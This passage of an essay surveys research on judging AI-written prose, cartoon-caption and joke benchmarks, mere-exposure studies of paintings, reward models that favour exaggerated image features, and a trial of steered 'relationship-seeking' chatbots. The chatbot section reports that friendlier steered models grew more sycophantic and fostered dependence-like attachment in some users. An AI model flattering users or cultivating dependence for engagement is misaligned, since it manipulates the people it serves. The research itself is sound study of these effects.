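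Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, examined the judges' reasons in the same experiment, using 131 lay judges. Lay judges often praised a passage for flowing well or being easy to follow. Experts wrote more, and discussed narrative voice, imagery and pacing. One lay judge complained about the "unbearably long" sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, a novelist known for them. On Hume's view, this reader lacked comparison, though she may still have been right that she wouldn't enjoy Wallace.

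Experts agreed with one another much more than general readers did, which fits Hume's picture but has other possible explanations. Most of them had been through similar programmes, which may have taught them the same preferences. They also earned $75 for ten comparisons of writing quality, while general readers earned about $15 an hour, so some of the difference may come from effort.

Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, looked for the same split in five older datasets, with 1,471 stories and 101 annotators. They measured 17 features of each story, such as sentence length and variation in emotional tone, and trained a separate model to predict each reader's preferences. The readers fell into two groups. The mostly lay group gave more weight to readability and rich vocabulary, while the mostly expert group gave more weight to the development of themes and the emotional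 course of the story. But each dataset used one type of reader, so experts and lay readers were largely judging different stories. Chakrabarty and colleagues avoided this problem by giving both groups the same passages.

Passage length may matter too. In *AI translation of literary texts is "fine"* (2026), avid readers compared human and AI translations of 8,000-word excerpts from recent books. They found the AI versions readable and hard to identify but valued the human versions more, and the quality of the AI versions varied more within a book. Hume's warning about beauty that soon stops pleasing suggests one reason why short passages might make AI writing seem better than it is, although this study also differs from the others in its readers and task.

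### What the label does to the judge

Many of these experiments hide who wrote the text, and there is good evidence that naming the author changes how it is judged. Haverals and Martin (2025), in *Everyone prefers human writers, including AI*, showed 556 people and 13 AI models passages by the French writer Raymond Queneau and GPT-4's versions of them, sometimes with the labels swapped. Both people and models favoured passages labelled as human. Researchers at Villanova University found the same bias with short stories, according to Digital Trends' *Study finds readers rate AI-written stories higher*, even though readers rated the AI stories higher overall.

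Readers' guesses are harder to interpret. In *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?* (2025), Czech speakers rated poems they believed to be by AI as much less imaginative than poems they believed to be human, whoever had written them. They may have rated a poem lower because they thought a machine wrote it, or guessed that a machine wrote it because they disliked it.

Hume would treat the label as a source of prejudice, since he wants the critic to consider only the work itself. Blind tests rely on the same assumption. Firth's observer knows everything, including who wrote the poem, but must still be impartial. The two ideals conflict if authorship is part of what readers value, as it may be in a memoir or a love letter.

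In interviews a few weeks after Chakrabarty and Dhillon's experiment, 21 of its expert judges discussed AI passages that they or other judges had preferred to human ones. Several lost confidence in their judgement, and one described herself as "pretty horrified". But they had learned only who wrote the passages, and the imagery and rhythm were the same as before. Another writer gave a better reason for doubt. She worried that she had been looking mainly for readability and had chosen the easier passage over the more distinctive one. That would be a mistake by her own standards, and she could have made it when comparing two human passages.

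### Choosing judges for a rating task

Creative writing datasets differ in whose judgments they count. *LitBench* (2025) uses Reddit upvotes as its measure of quality, and acknowledges that it reflects the preferences of those communities. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) describes a set of writing comparisons judged by 11 professional evaluators, who spent eight hours learning to apply a shared scoring guide. A comparison counted only if at least two of three annotators agreed and the scores differed by at least one point. The data are more consistent partly because the training taught the judges to agree and partly because the filter removed close cases.

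Many training methods reduce readers' judgments to a single label, which is less reliable when readers disagree. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) warns that when agreement is close to chance level, the majority vote depends heavily on which readers were sampled. It proposes recording the range of preferences instead. A developer could then train one model for people who want an easy read and another for admirers of Wallace, without deciding which group has better taste.

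Sometimes, though, one group has missed something, and Hume's story suggests a way to find out. After lay readers choose between two passages, an expert could point out a cliché or a contradiction and ask them to choose again. If they change their minds and keep to the new choice after the expert leaves, they had probably overlooked something they care about, and their second choice is the better evidence. If they see the cliché and don't mind it, the disagreement is a matter of taste.

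An expert can also talk people into sharing her preferences, which could bias this test. A developer could check for this by having lay readers explain to experts what they enjoyed, and by including some trials in which the expert points out a flaw that isn't there. If the invented flaw persuades readers as easily as a real one, their second choice reflects the expert's influence more than the text.

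## Cartoon captions: what it takes for a machine's joke to be funny

Every week *The New Yorker* prints a cartoon without a caption and asks readers to supply one. According to *Humor in Collective Discourse* (2015), the editors choose three finalists and readers vote for the winner. For about eight years a research site also let the public rate the other entries, so we have judgments of many captions from both a few experienced editors and a very large crowd. Neither group has independent evidence, like the key at the bottom of Hume's cask, to check its judgments against.

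### How votes become a score

Visitors to the site rate each caption they see with the cartoon as "funny", "somewhat funny" or "unfunny". In *Humor in AI* (2024), Zhang, Jain and colleagues released more than 250 million of these ratings, covering over 2.2 million captions. About 7,000 captions arrive each week, so the site uses a bandit algorithm, which sends more voters to captions that are doing well. A leading caption collects between 1,000 and 5,000 ratings, and one with little chance of winning collects fewer than 100. This finds the funniest caption with fewer ratings, but gives only rough scores for the rest.

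*Do Androids Laugh at Electric Sheep?* (2022) tested whether models could match captions to cartoons, pick the caption with the higher average rating from a pair, and explain the jokes. Zhang and colleagues also had models write captions. Training with RLHF, or with a variant that skips the reward model, gave limited results, and the GPT-4 and Claude models of the time did worse than the best human contestants.

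*Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) does not treat the crowd's scores as the truth about a caption, and uses the editors' choices as its main label. A simple classifier ranked the captions in its data almost perfectly by picking up on differences in formatting. It scored 0.996, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, but 0.730 once those differences were removed.

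### Teaching a model one crowd's taste

Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Creativity Understanding Gap*, gave models pairs of captions from the same contest, one from the crowd's top ten and one from around rank 1,000, and counted how often a model chose the higher-ranked one. The models read a description of the cartoon instead of seeing it, and almost a quarter of the machine-written descriptions contained errors.

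| Set-up | Pairs on which the model matched the crowd |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o with the original descriptions | 70% |
| GPT-4o with corrected descriptions | 73% |
| The same, plus GPT-4o's explanations of the jokes | 71% |
| The same, plus explanations by o1-preview, a reasoning model | 76% |
| A model fine-tuned on the crowd's rankings | 82.4% |

The team's humour expert judged that more than 85% of o1-preview's explanations captured the joke, yet the model given those explanations still often chose the less popular caption. Asking it to act as a New Yorker voter barely helped. Fine-tuning on the votes from 279 contests raised its accuracy to 82.4% on 100 contests it had not seen. Zhou and colleagues say this matches human experts, although they also give the experts' score as 90%.

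We would expect this if funniness depends on responses, since the model could explain the jokes but lacked information about the readers. It isn't proof, because the model would have learned just as well from votes that tracked some independent standard of funniness. But if there were one such standard, a model trained on one audience's votes should do nearly as well with another audience.

Tikhonov and Ivanov (2026), in *lmfaoooo at SemEval-2026 Task 1*, compared the joke preferences of three audiences, using votes from Reddit, judgements by hired raters, and 2,543 comparisons from their own joke-voting site. A model trained on Reddit predicted 83% of Reddit's preferences but only 52% and 51% of the other two audiences', where guessing would give 50%. A model trained on the hired raters predicted the other audiences better, with 72% on Reddit and 66% on the voting site. A clear punchline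 mattered to all three audiences, while some other features mattered to only one. Some of the gap may arise because a joke's votes on Reddit also depend on how many people happened to see it.

### Machine jokes in front of voters

The largest recent test of machine-written jokes took place at SemEval, a series of competitions in which research teams build systems for the same language task. Castro, Chiruzzo and colleagues (2026), in *SemEval-2026 Task 1: MWAHAHA*, report on the humour competition they organised, which drew 37 teams. Systems wrote short jokes in English, Spanish and Chinese, and captions for GIFs. To make it harder to recite old material, each joke had to include an unusual pair of words or relate to a recent headline. (In an earlier test that Tikhonov and Ivanov cite, over 90% of 1,008 jokes from ChatGPT were repeats of the same 25.)

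According to the MWAHAHA results page, members of the public and paid raters saw two outputs at a time and chose the funnier one, and the organisers turned the votes into chess-style ratings. The organisers also entered a baseline, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash with simple prompts, which tied for first place in every part of the competition.

Tikhonov and Ivanov's system, which also ranked first in English and Chinese, was far more elaborate. It had Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 write 50 candidates for each prompt, then used a model of human preferences to choose among them. In English it earned a rating of 1041 (95% confidence interval 1009 to 1064). On the usual chess scale, a system with a 55-point lead, the width of that interval, would win about 58% of the time. Choosing carefully among many jokes may help, but this competition was too small or too close to show how much.

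A rating of this kind only ranks systems against each other, so one of two dull jokes still wins. Tikhonov and Ivanov trained their model on votes from a site where people can answer that both jokes are bad, but the researchers discarded those answers, so the model learned which of two jokes people prefer, not whether either is good. Absolute scores partly solve this problem. In *On the Wings of Imagination* (2026), 12 people rated machine captions from 1 to 5. The best system averaged 3.51 on one set of cartoons, about halfway between "moderately funny" and "funny", and the next best averaged 3.11.

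### How well model judges predict human laughter

Human votes are slow and expensive to collect, so many researchers use a language model as the judge. Agrawal and Mamidi (2026), in *Does Bigger Mean Funnier?*, had five versions of the Qwen3 model, from 8 billion to 235 billion parameters, write jokes on 50 themes. An automated judge ranked the models in exact order of size. Human annotators' judgments showed no significant difference between the models overall, though the annotators preferred the largest model on the themes where they agreed with each other. The automated judge was also far more biased than the annotators by a joke's length and its position in the comparison, so its ranking may partly reflect things other than humour.

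In *Cards Against LLMs*, Fettach, Bied and colleagues (2026) had five models play rounds of the party game Cards Against Humanity that people had already played, choosing the funniest of ten cards 9,894 times. Every model matched the human choice only modestly more often than chance, and the models agreed with one another much more than with people. Agreement among model judges is therefore poor evidence that people would laugh.

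Models also seem to miss failures that are obvious to people. *Assessing the Capabilities of LLMs in Humor* (2025) used *oogiri*, a Japanese comedy game in which players give funny answers to a prompt. People rated answers unrelated to the prompt as not funny at all, but the models gave them high scores.

A model judging jokes can't agree with people much better than people agree with each other. Tikhonov and Ivanov note that even careful human labelling of humour often shows limited agreement, and cite a pun dataset with a Fleiss' kappa of about 0.49, where 1 would be complete agreement. A low match between a model's judgments and people's may mean that the model has no sense of humour, or that people agreed too little for it to match them.

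### What amuses and what merits amusement

All these scores record what amused somebody. On the simplest theory of humor, that is enough, because whatever amuses us is funny. Deen's *What Could It Mean to Say That Today's Stand-Up Audiences Are Too Sensitive?* presents the criticism that funniness depends on what merits laughter, not on what normal audiences actually laugh at.

The philosophers Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson hold a fitting-attitude theory of humor. On this theory, to call a caption funny is to say that amusement is a fitting response to it, as fear is a fitting response to danger. Patridge and Jordan (2017) defend a version of the theory in *Fitting Attitude Theory and the Normativity of Jokes*. They point out that people say "come on, it isn't that funny" to someone who is laughing, which would be odd if her laughter settled how funny the joke was.

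Whether amusement is fitting is a separate question from whether it is decent. D'Arms and Jacobson call it the "moralistic fallacy" to conclude that a joke isn't funny because laughing at it would be wrong. A joke about a dead man may be cruel at his funeral and still be funny.

The opposite view is that a joke's moral faults count against its funniness. In *Just Joking*, Gaut (1998) describes a strong form of this view, on which the racist jokes that earlier generations found hilarious were never funny. *Beyond a Joke* defends a form of it by arguing that people can be amused only by something they see as harmless. D'Arms and Jacobson could accept this as a fact about when people are amused and still deny that it settles when amusement is fitting. Patridge and Jordan take a middle view, that a joke's immorality is not itself a reason against amusement but can cancel the reasons for amusement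 the joke would otherwise provide.

Another philosopher, David Shoemaker, takes a third position. *Living a Wisecracking Life*, by Shoemaker and Franken, discusses wisecracks, the jokes people make to and about each other in conversation. Shoemaker argues that things that usually call for anger, such as deceiving someone, can help make a wisecrack funny. So a moral fault can add to the humour, even if the wisecrack is also too offensive to make. He also thinks a listener can fail to see what is funny. According to the Irish Rover, a newspaper at the University of Notre Dame, he told an audience there that ideology blocks humour when people laugh at a joke about the other side but not at one with the same structure about their own.

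These positions imply different readings of a low score for an offensive caption. The raters may have been right that it isn't funny, they may have been judging its decency instead, or their sense of humour may have been blocked. Deen adds that too little moral sensitivity distorts an audience's response, as does too much. A developer can at least ask about humour and offence separately. In a 2021 SemEval competition on humour, Meaney and colleagues had 20 people rate each of 10,000 short texts on both.

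### Laughs for the wrong kind of reason

Patridge and Jordan imagine Jerry Seinfeld holding a loaded pistol to the head of fellow comedian Sarah Silverman and ordering her to be amused. She now has a good reason to be amused, but it has no bearing on whether Seinfeld is funny. Anyone who defines the funny as what there is reason to find amusing has to exclude reasons like this one, a difficulty philosophers call the wrong kind of reason problem. The usual answer is that only reasons concerning the joke itself count, such as its wordplay or the absurdity of the scene.

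A bribe works like the pistol. Paying raters a dollar for each "funny" vote gives them a reason to vote that way but doesn't help them find the caption amusing. Laughing gas makes people laugh without giving them a reason to. Shaw notes in *Philosophy of Humor* that people laugh from gas, tickling or shock without finding anything humorous. The bribe would raise the number of votes and the gas would raise the number of laughs, but neither would make the joke better.

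A laugh track is harder to classify because it can make viewers find the joke itself more amusing. Patridge and Jordan regard contagious laughter as a normal part of telling jokes. They describe philosophers in a bar after a conference who trade jokes they know are bad and laugh more because everyone else is laughing. They think good company can make features of a joke give people a reason to be amused when they otherwise wouldn't, so the joke really is funnier when told in that bar.

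If that is right, a friend's laughter can improve the telling of a joke. A laugh track only simulates company, and it plays the same laughter whether or not the line deserves it. It may make the viewer's evening more enjoyable, but it doesn't improve the script. One could test for such effects by removing the payment, the gas or the recorded laughter and seeing whether the same people still find the joke funny.

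This test doesn't catch the program that sends daily puns, because its subscribers laugh at the puns themselves. A defender of the merit view can say that they now laugh more than the puns deserve. But they could reply that a year of practice taught them to notice what was good in the puns, just as it takes some philosophy to enjoy a parody of Plato. (A year of the same pun could equally have bored them.)

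Patridge and Jordan admit that if a friend understands a joke and still isn't amused, all anyone can do is repeat the facts about it and insist that it's funny. The same is true when a friend is amused too much. So the merit view allows that the subscribers could be wrong, but doesn't provide a way to find out whether they are.

### When nobody is mistaken

Suppose one reader loves slapstick and another is bored by it. Many people think neither is mistaken, and philosophers call such a case a *faultless disagreement*. This is a problem for the view that a joke either merits amusement or doesn't, since on that view one of the readers must be wrong about any slapstick joke.

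When one reader calls a caption funny and another says it isn't, contextualists add a hidden "to me" to each verdict. Both readers then say something true, but they no longer disagree, any more than two people who give their own heights. Relativists hold that the two verdicts do contradict each other, and that each is true relative to the perspective of the person who gives it. This means giving up the ordinary idea that a statement is simply true or false.

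Patridge and Jordan think a joke gives people a reason that permits amusement without requiring it. An overgrown garden gives its owner a reason to weed it, but she isn't irrational if she doesn't feel like doing it. Likewise, a reader who isn't amused by a funny caption has done nothing wrong. Patridge and Jordan hold beliefs to a stricter standard. In their view, someone who would rather watch *Iron Man* than *Moonlight* is blameless, but someone who claims *Iron Man* is the greater achievement in cinema is probably mistaken. This accounts for most everyday differences in taste, though it implies that a reader who sincerely believes slapstick is never funny is wrong.

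An average rating hides how much readers disagree. If "unfunny" scores 1, "somewhat funny" 2 and "funny" 3, a caption that everyone finds somewhat funny averages 2, and so does one that half the readers find funny and half find unfunny. If only 45% find the second caption funny and 55% find it unfunny, its average falls to 1.9, and a model trained on averages will learn to prefer the first caption, which nobody rated "funny".

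Each theory gives a different reason to distrust that average. For a contextualist, it combines answers to different questions, since each reader reported what was funny to her. On Patridge and Jordan's view, an "unfunny" vote may only mean that the reader doesn't enjoy that sort of joke, which is weak evidence that the joke is bad. A "funny" vote is stronger evidence that the joke is good, unless the reader laughs at everything. This would be a reason to count the readers who were amused instead of averaging everyone's scores, at least when the aim is to find good jokes rather than inoffensive ones.

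Meaney (2020), in *Crossing the Line*, objected to averaging on similar grounds and proposed grouping ratings by the raters' demographic background. The 2021 competition went further by asking systems to predict which texts would divide their raters, which proved harder than recognising humour. Grouping also has limits, because two people of the same age and nationality can differ over slapstick, and the persona prompts in Zhou and colleagues' experiment show that a description of a group may tell a model little about that group's taste.

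### Jokes without a teller

Captions rated on a screen lack much of what makes people laugh in a room. Zribi, Cafiero and colleagues (2026), in *Timing In stand-up Comedy*, measured movement and laughter in 90 filmed comedy specials. Across 24 topics, comedians tended to get more laughter on those where they moved less (correlation −0.75). This fits with comedians going still before a punchline, but the correlation can't show that the stillness caused the laughter.

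The identity of the teller matters too. In *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor* (2026), human annotators and two language models all found jokes less acceptable when a privileged speaker aimed them at a marginalised listener. Shoemaker goes further in a 2025 essay quoted on the website Brothers Judd. He describes a kind of amusement that people feel only in the give-and-take of a relationship and that disappears when they start to quarrel, so a stranger rating a transcript of their jokes wouldn't feel it.

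Captions lose less of their humor in a rating task than most jokes do, because they are written to be read, but they still lose some surprise. A rater who has already seen thirty captions for the same drawing no longer finds the drawing strange, and knows before reading the next one that it is meant to be funny.

The loss also makes it hard to compare machines with comedians. In *The Roast of GPT4o*, Lemmens, Genette and colleagues (2026) mixed snippets from televised celebrity roasts, in which comedians insult a guest of honour, with insults written by GPT-4o. People who didn't know which was which rated the two about equally. But at the roasts, the comedians had to deliver their insults to the celebrity's face.

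## Paintings, generated images and companion chatbots: reactions that change with exposure

People usually hear a joke once, but they may live with a picture for years, and many now talk to the same chatbot every day, so their reactions have time to change. Psychologists have measured changes in both directions. The *mere exposure effect* is an increase in liking for something after repeated encounters with it. *Habituation* is the weakening of a response to a repeated stimulus. Either effect is a problem for the view that a picture is good if it pleases suitable people in suitable conditions, because the same person, in the same light, may enjoy it on the first day and not on the thirtieth, or the reverse.

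### Liking that grows with repetition

In early 1967 a student attended a class at Oregon State University inside a black bag, with only his bare feet showing. According to the professor, the other students were hostile at first, then curious and finally friendly. The psychologist Robert Zajonc opened *Attitudinal Effects of Mere Exposure* (1968) with this news story. He proposed that repeated exposure to a thing is generally enough to make people like it more, even if nothing pleasant comes with it.

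Zajonc first collected correlations. High-school students rated roses at 5.55 out of 6 and cowslips at 2.54, and "rose" is a far more common word in print than "cowslip". He noted that growers may plant many roses because people like them, or people may like roses because so many are growing. This resembles Socrates' question about the gods, but it is about causes, and an experiment can help answer it.

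Zajonc showed 72 people twelve seven-letter words that he passed off as Turkish. Each person saw some words 25 times, others ten, five, two or one time, and some not at all. Across the whole group, every word appeared equally often at each frequency, so nicer-sounding words couldn't bias the comparison. Zajonc then told people that the words were adjectives and asked them to guess how good or bad each meaning was, from 0 to 6. All twelve words got better ratings from people who had seen them more often. He repeated the experiment with Chinese-like characters that nobody could pronounce, and with yearbook photographs of men, where he asked people how much they thought they would like each man. The effect appeared for eleven of the twelve characters and nine of the twelve faces.

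| What people saw | Average rating, never shown before | Average rating after 25 showings |
|---|---|---|
| "Turkish" words | 2.56 | 3.61 |
| Chinese-like characters | 2.67 | 3.78 |
| Photographs of men | 2.79 | 3.61 |

Ratings of the words and characters rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of showings, so going from five to ten added about as much as going from one to two. The first few showings therefore matter most, and ten more should change very little once something is familiar.

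Zajonc proposed that new things make people and animals slightly wary, and that the wariness fades if nothing bad happens. To check this, he measured how much each word changed the electrical conductance of people's skin, a sign of arousal. The response shrank with each showing and levelled off after seven or eight. If he was right, habituation and growing liking are sometimes the same process, a weakening of the initial wariness. He also cited experiments by Harrison in which people spent more effort exploring the words, characters and faces that others liked less (correlations between −0.60 and −0.69). So the time people spend looking at a picture can be a poor guide to whether they like it.

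### Famous paintings and the library shelf

James Cutting (2003), a psychologist at Cornell University, asked whether repetition works the same way outside the laboratory. He used the collection of Gustave Caillebotte, a rich French painter who bought his Impressionist friends' work and left it to the state. Cutting paired each of 66 pictures from the collection with another by the same artist, similar in style and subject. He and an assistant then searched Cornell's libraries for reproductions of all 132 pictures and found 4,232 in 980 books.

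When 166 students said which picture in each pair they liked better, they chose the one that appeared in more books 59% of the time. They said they recognised fewer than 3% of the pictures, so they weren't just choosing paintings they remembered. The preference was equally strong among students who visited museums and students who didn't. Cutting concluded that repetition helps keep famous paintings famous. Museums and publishers reproduce them, and the public comes to like them, which rewards the museums and publishers.

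Some of Cutting's colleagues suggested that publishers might also reproduce the better pictures more often, and that students might be able to see which ones are better. Cutting wrote that he didn't believe this "for a moment". His first evidence against it was that a group of children aged six to nine chose the more reproduced picture only 51% of the time. That is weak evidence, because adults may have learned to see quality that children miss, as Hume's practised critics do.

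Cutting's classroom experiment is stronger evidence. Over 21 lectures to a different group of students, he showed 51 of the pairs as two-second slides, without comment. He showed the less reproduced picture of each pair four times and the other picture once. At the end, the students chose the more reproduced picture only 48% of the time, compared with 57% for the earlier students on the same pairs. A few extra seconds of viewing had removed the preference for pictures that had been reproduced more over a century of publishing. If students had been judging quality alone, the slides should have made no difference.

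Cutting prefers to explain everything by exposure, but he admits that quality could also play a part. His design was unlikely to detect an effect of quality, because all the painters were famous and he had matched the two pictures in each pair as closely as he could.

Repetition doesn't help forever. Montoya, Horton and colleagues (2017), in *A re-examination of the mere exposure effect*, combined 268 curves from 81 articles and found that liking typically follows an inverted U, rising and then falling. In its simplest form, liking after n showings is

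L(n) = a + bn − cn²,

where a is the starting level and b and c are positive. Liking then peaks at n = b/2c. With invented values of b = 0.4 and c = 0.02, it would peak at the tenth showing and be back where it started by the twentieth. Montoya and colleagues found this shape for things people saw but not for things they heard, and concluded that existing theories didn't explain the pattern well. An experiment that stops early can therefore find only growth, and one that starts with something already familiar can find only decline.

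### Kinkade's paintings on the fourth look

Four philosophers asked whether exposure would make people like bad pictures more, as it had with Cutting's Impressionists. In *How do you know if 'bad' art really is bad?*, Meskin, Moore and colleagues (2013) showed students paintings by John Everett Millais, a respected nineteenth-century English painter, and Thomas Kinkade, an American who sold his work as the "Painter of Light" and whose paintings one critic called "a kitsch crime against aesthetics". According to the University of Leeds, in *Does increased exposure to a piece of art make us like it more?*, over 100 students took part, including a control group, and the others saw each picture either once or four to five times before everyone rated how much they liked it.

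Repeated exposure lowered people's liking for the Kinkades but not for the Millais paintings. The website Big Think reports that people liked the Kinkades slightly more at first. If so, a developer who asked only for first impressions would have picked the wrong painter. Meskin and colleagues concluded that the effect of exposure depends on artistic value. As a "rough and ready test", they suggest that a picture is probably bad if people like it less after seeing it several times.

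The repeated slides may have changed the students, or they may have helped the students see the pictures as they are. Looking again can reveal faults. By the fourth look, a student might have noticed that every window in a painted village glows as brightly as the sunset. Her lower rating would then be the better informed one, for the same reason that Hume distrusted florid beauty that pleases on a first reading and soon becomes tiresome.

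But the students may just have grown tired of the Kinkades, as people do of shapes and symbols with no artistic merit. They weren't tired of the whole slideshow, since their liking for the Millais paintings, shown in the same session, didn't decline in the same way. Still, if Kinkade's paintings are simpler, or more like one another, liking for them might reach the falling part of the inverted U sooner.

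On a response-dependent account of beauty, this second explanation may count against the paintings too. A picture has a tendency to please, bore or annoy on the tenth viewing as well as the first, and someone choosing a picture for a bedroom wall cares about both. If Kinkade's paintings reliably bore normal viewers within a week, that is a fact about the paintings, just as breaking when dropped is a fact about a glass. Repeated viewing can reveal something lasting about a picture even as it changes the viewer's reaction.

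Further experiments could separate the two explanations. If the students had only grown tired of the pictures, their liking should recover after a month without seeing them. If they had noticed a fault, pointing it out to someone who has never seen the painting should lower her first rating. Students who noticed a fault should also be able to describe it, though people are not always good at explaining their tastes.

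The evidence for this test of bad art is thin. The experiment had one painter on each side, and Kinkade and Millais differ in much besides quality, including their century and their reputations. As Meskin and colleagues describe it, the Millais result shows that people don't come to like good pictures less, but the test also requires that they come to like them more. For the follow-up, Meskin and colleagues considered using paintings by Armen Eloyan as examples of bad art, but dropped them after coming to like them more, which isn't supposed to happen with bad pictures. This is a problem because anyone who chooses bad pictures this way is bound to find that people tire of them.

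### Superstimuli and generated images

The biologist Niko Tinbergen found an extreme case of a misleading first reaction in birds. A herring gull chick pecks at the red spot on its parent's bill, and the parent brings up food. Around 1950 Tinbergen offered chicks models of different shapes and colours in place of the parent. A thin red rod with white bands near its tip drew more pecks than a lifelike model of a gull's head. Other birds showed similar preferences. An oystercatcher, for example, would try to sit on a giant model egg instead of its own.

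The rod is a *superstimulus*, an artificial stimulus that triggers a response more strongly than anything the response evolved or was learned for. A chick seems to react to several features, such as redness, contrast and a slender shape, and it reacts most when all of them are strong at once. This works well in nature because no gull has a bill like a striped rod, so the lack of an upper limit on the chick's preference has never left a chick hungry. The pecking can also be judged by a standard independent of that preference, which is whether it gets the chick fed, and pecking at the rod does not.

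A similar thing could happen when developers use RLHF on an image generator, with a reward model trained on people's choices between pairs of images. Suppose that 60% of people prefer a portrait with slightly warmer light to one without it. With the usual logistic function, the reward model scores the warmer portrait about 0.4 points higher. If it has learned to add another 0.4 for each further step of warmth, it scores a portrait ten steps warmer 4 points higher and predicts that 98% of people would prefer it. Nobody has made that comparison, because the raters saw only ordinary portraits, just as gulls met only ordinary bills.

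If people find the warmer portrait garish, it is a superstimulus only for the reward model. If they love it at first sight more than any photograph, it is a superstimulus for them too, and a new round of first impressions will confirm the reward model's score.

People often say they can recognise a generated picture by its smooth skin, golden light, strong colours and blurred background. Training on predicted ratings is a plausible cause of this "AI look", since each of these features could help a picture win a quick comparison. The choice of training pictures also matters, as do settings that make a generator follow its instructions more closely but can also exaggerate colour and contrast.

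Raters may sincerely prefer the look, but they compare two images and move on, while the public may see the same glow every day on book covers, advertisements and social media. Experiments that repeat a single picture don't show how quickly people tire of a style shared by thousands of different ones. People may also dislike the look because they have learned that it means a machine made the picture. Readers similarly give lower ratings to stories and poems they believe to be machine-made.

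A chick's response to the rod is largely inborn, whereas people learn, compare and become suspicious. For people, adding more of an attractive feature might soon stop making something better. Recent chatbot trials tested this directly and followed people's reactions over a month.

### Varying how friendly a chatbot is

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports two randomised trials with 3,534 adults in the United Kingdom. The trials tested what happens when a chatbot acts as if it wants a relationship with its user, by joking, expressing emotions, claiming to have had experiences, confiding in the user and showing interest in the friendship. A third of participants in the longer trial had used AI for company or emotional support in the previous year, mostly through general assistants such as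 ChatGPT.

The researchers used Llama 3.1 70B, a language model that Meta lets anyone download. A model of this kind processes text in layers, each of which passes a long list of numbers, called activations, to the next. Kirk and colleagues used about 16,000 examples, each with a friendly and an impersonal reply, to find a second list of numbers, called a steering vector. Adding this vector to the activations makes friendly replies more likely than impersonal ones, and subtracting it does the reverse. If A stands for the activations and v for the vector, the altered model uses

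A + λv,

where λ is the dose. The trials used five doses: −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. At 0 the model behaves as usual, at 1 it is at its friendliest, and at −1 it is cold and formal.

Developers could instead instruct a model to be friendly, but users can get the model to abandon its instructions. When the researchers simulated users who asked for a change of manner halfway through a conversation, the friendliness of instructed models shifted by 3.9 to 4.5 points on a ten-point scale. Steered models shifted by less than 0.25 points, even at doses stronger than those in the trials. In a preliminary test with 297 people, friendliness rose steadily with the dose and the replies stayed coherent. However, the friendlier models were also more sycophantic, so steering did not change friendliness alone.

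In the main trial, 2,028 people signed up to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and 1,820 of them reached the final session. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the five doses, to conversations about either personal matters or British politics, and to a chatbot with or without a memory of earlier conversations. A second trial gave 1,506 other people the same range of chatbots for a single session and questioned them again about a month later. The researchers did not randomly assign people to one trial or the other, so comparisons between the trials are less secure than comparisons within either one.

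After every conversation, people rated how likeable, engaging and helpful the chatbot was from 0 to 100. The ratings for likeability and engagement rose with the dose up to 0.5 and fell again at 1. Kirk and colleagues fitted a curve of the form

rating = β₀ + β₁λ + β₂λ² + β₃λ³,

with β₁ positive and the other two coefficients of λ negative. At small positive doses the first of these terms dominates, so more friendliness raises the rating. As λ approaches 1 the two negative terms grow faster and pull the rating down. Attachment to the chatbot and the wish for AI companionship in future also peaked at 0.5. Since the trials tried only five doses, the true peak could lie somewhat to either side.

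So people didn't behave like gull chicks, at least at this range of doses. Kirk and colleagues compare the recoil with the "uncanny valley", the unease that an almost human robot can cause. This limit on the appeal of friendliness protects people less than it might seem to, because developers who search for the highest rating will settle near the peak, and they may already be close. Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4.1 score 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 on how relationship-seeking their replies were. The scores rose by about one point a year on a ten-point scale, and the typical 2025 model matched a dose of about 0.28.

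### Liking less and wanting more

In the first session, people rated the friendly chatbots 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Ratings of the friendly chatbots fell by 0.17 points per session, a case of habituation, while ratings of the cold ones rose by 0.19 points, much as Zajonc's students came to like characters they couldn't read. If both trends had continued at the same rate, the gap would have closed after about another twelve sessions, though nobody has run the trial that long. Helpfulness ratings stayed steady, and the friendly chatbots were no more helpful than the cold ones.

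Other measures went the opposite way. Psychologists who study addiction distinguish *liking* something (enjoying it) from *wanting* it (being driven to seek it out). The two usually go together, but a smoker may crave a cigarette that she no longer enjoys. To measure wanting, Kirk and colleagues asked people each week how sad they were that the week's conversations had finished. The table compares friendly chatbots (positive doses) with cold ones (negative doses).

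| Measure | Friendly minus cold, in points out of 100 | Course over the four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.4 | Gap shrank from 11 points to 4 |
| Helpful | +0.2, no detectable difference | Stable |
| Feeling understood by the chatbot | +10.3 | Fell for all, faster for friendlier chatbots |
| Sadness when the conversations ended | +6.0 | Rose for all, faster for friendlier chatbots |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 | Compared at the start and the end only |

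Growing attachment together with fading excitement is normal in human friendships, and Kirk and colleagues point out that it can be healthy. They were worried because the sense of being understood also declined, so people missed the chatbot more while feeling less connected to it.

Some of the sadness may have had little to do with the chatbots. It rose most in the final week, even among people with cold chatbots, when participants were about to lose a daily routine that earned them £12 an hour. Losing the routine can't explain why sadness rose faster with the friendlier chatbots. Because participants were paid, the trial also could not show who would have come back without the money.

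To test behaviour, the researchers let people choose at the end whether to spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot. Of those who had talked to one for a month, 44% did, and the odds were about twice as high as after a single session. But people with the coldest chatbots also said goodbye often, and 15.8% of those who did felt worse afterwards. Saying goodbye is therefore a less direct sign of affection than it appears.

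Changes in liking and wanting varied between people. Over the month, both rose for 45.2% and both fell for 18.1%. Another 13.8% came to like the chatbot more without wanting it more, and 23.0% wanted it more while liking it less, the pattern that resembles dependence. Some people will be in this last group only because their ratings were noisy, so the comparison between friendly and cold chatbots is more informative than the 23%. The researchers estimate that one more person showed the pattern for every 23 who used a friendly chatbot instead of a cold one. The estimate was one more in every 11 when they compared friendly chatbots in personal conversations with cold ones in political conversations.

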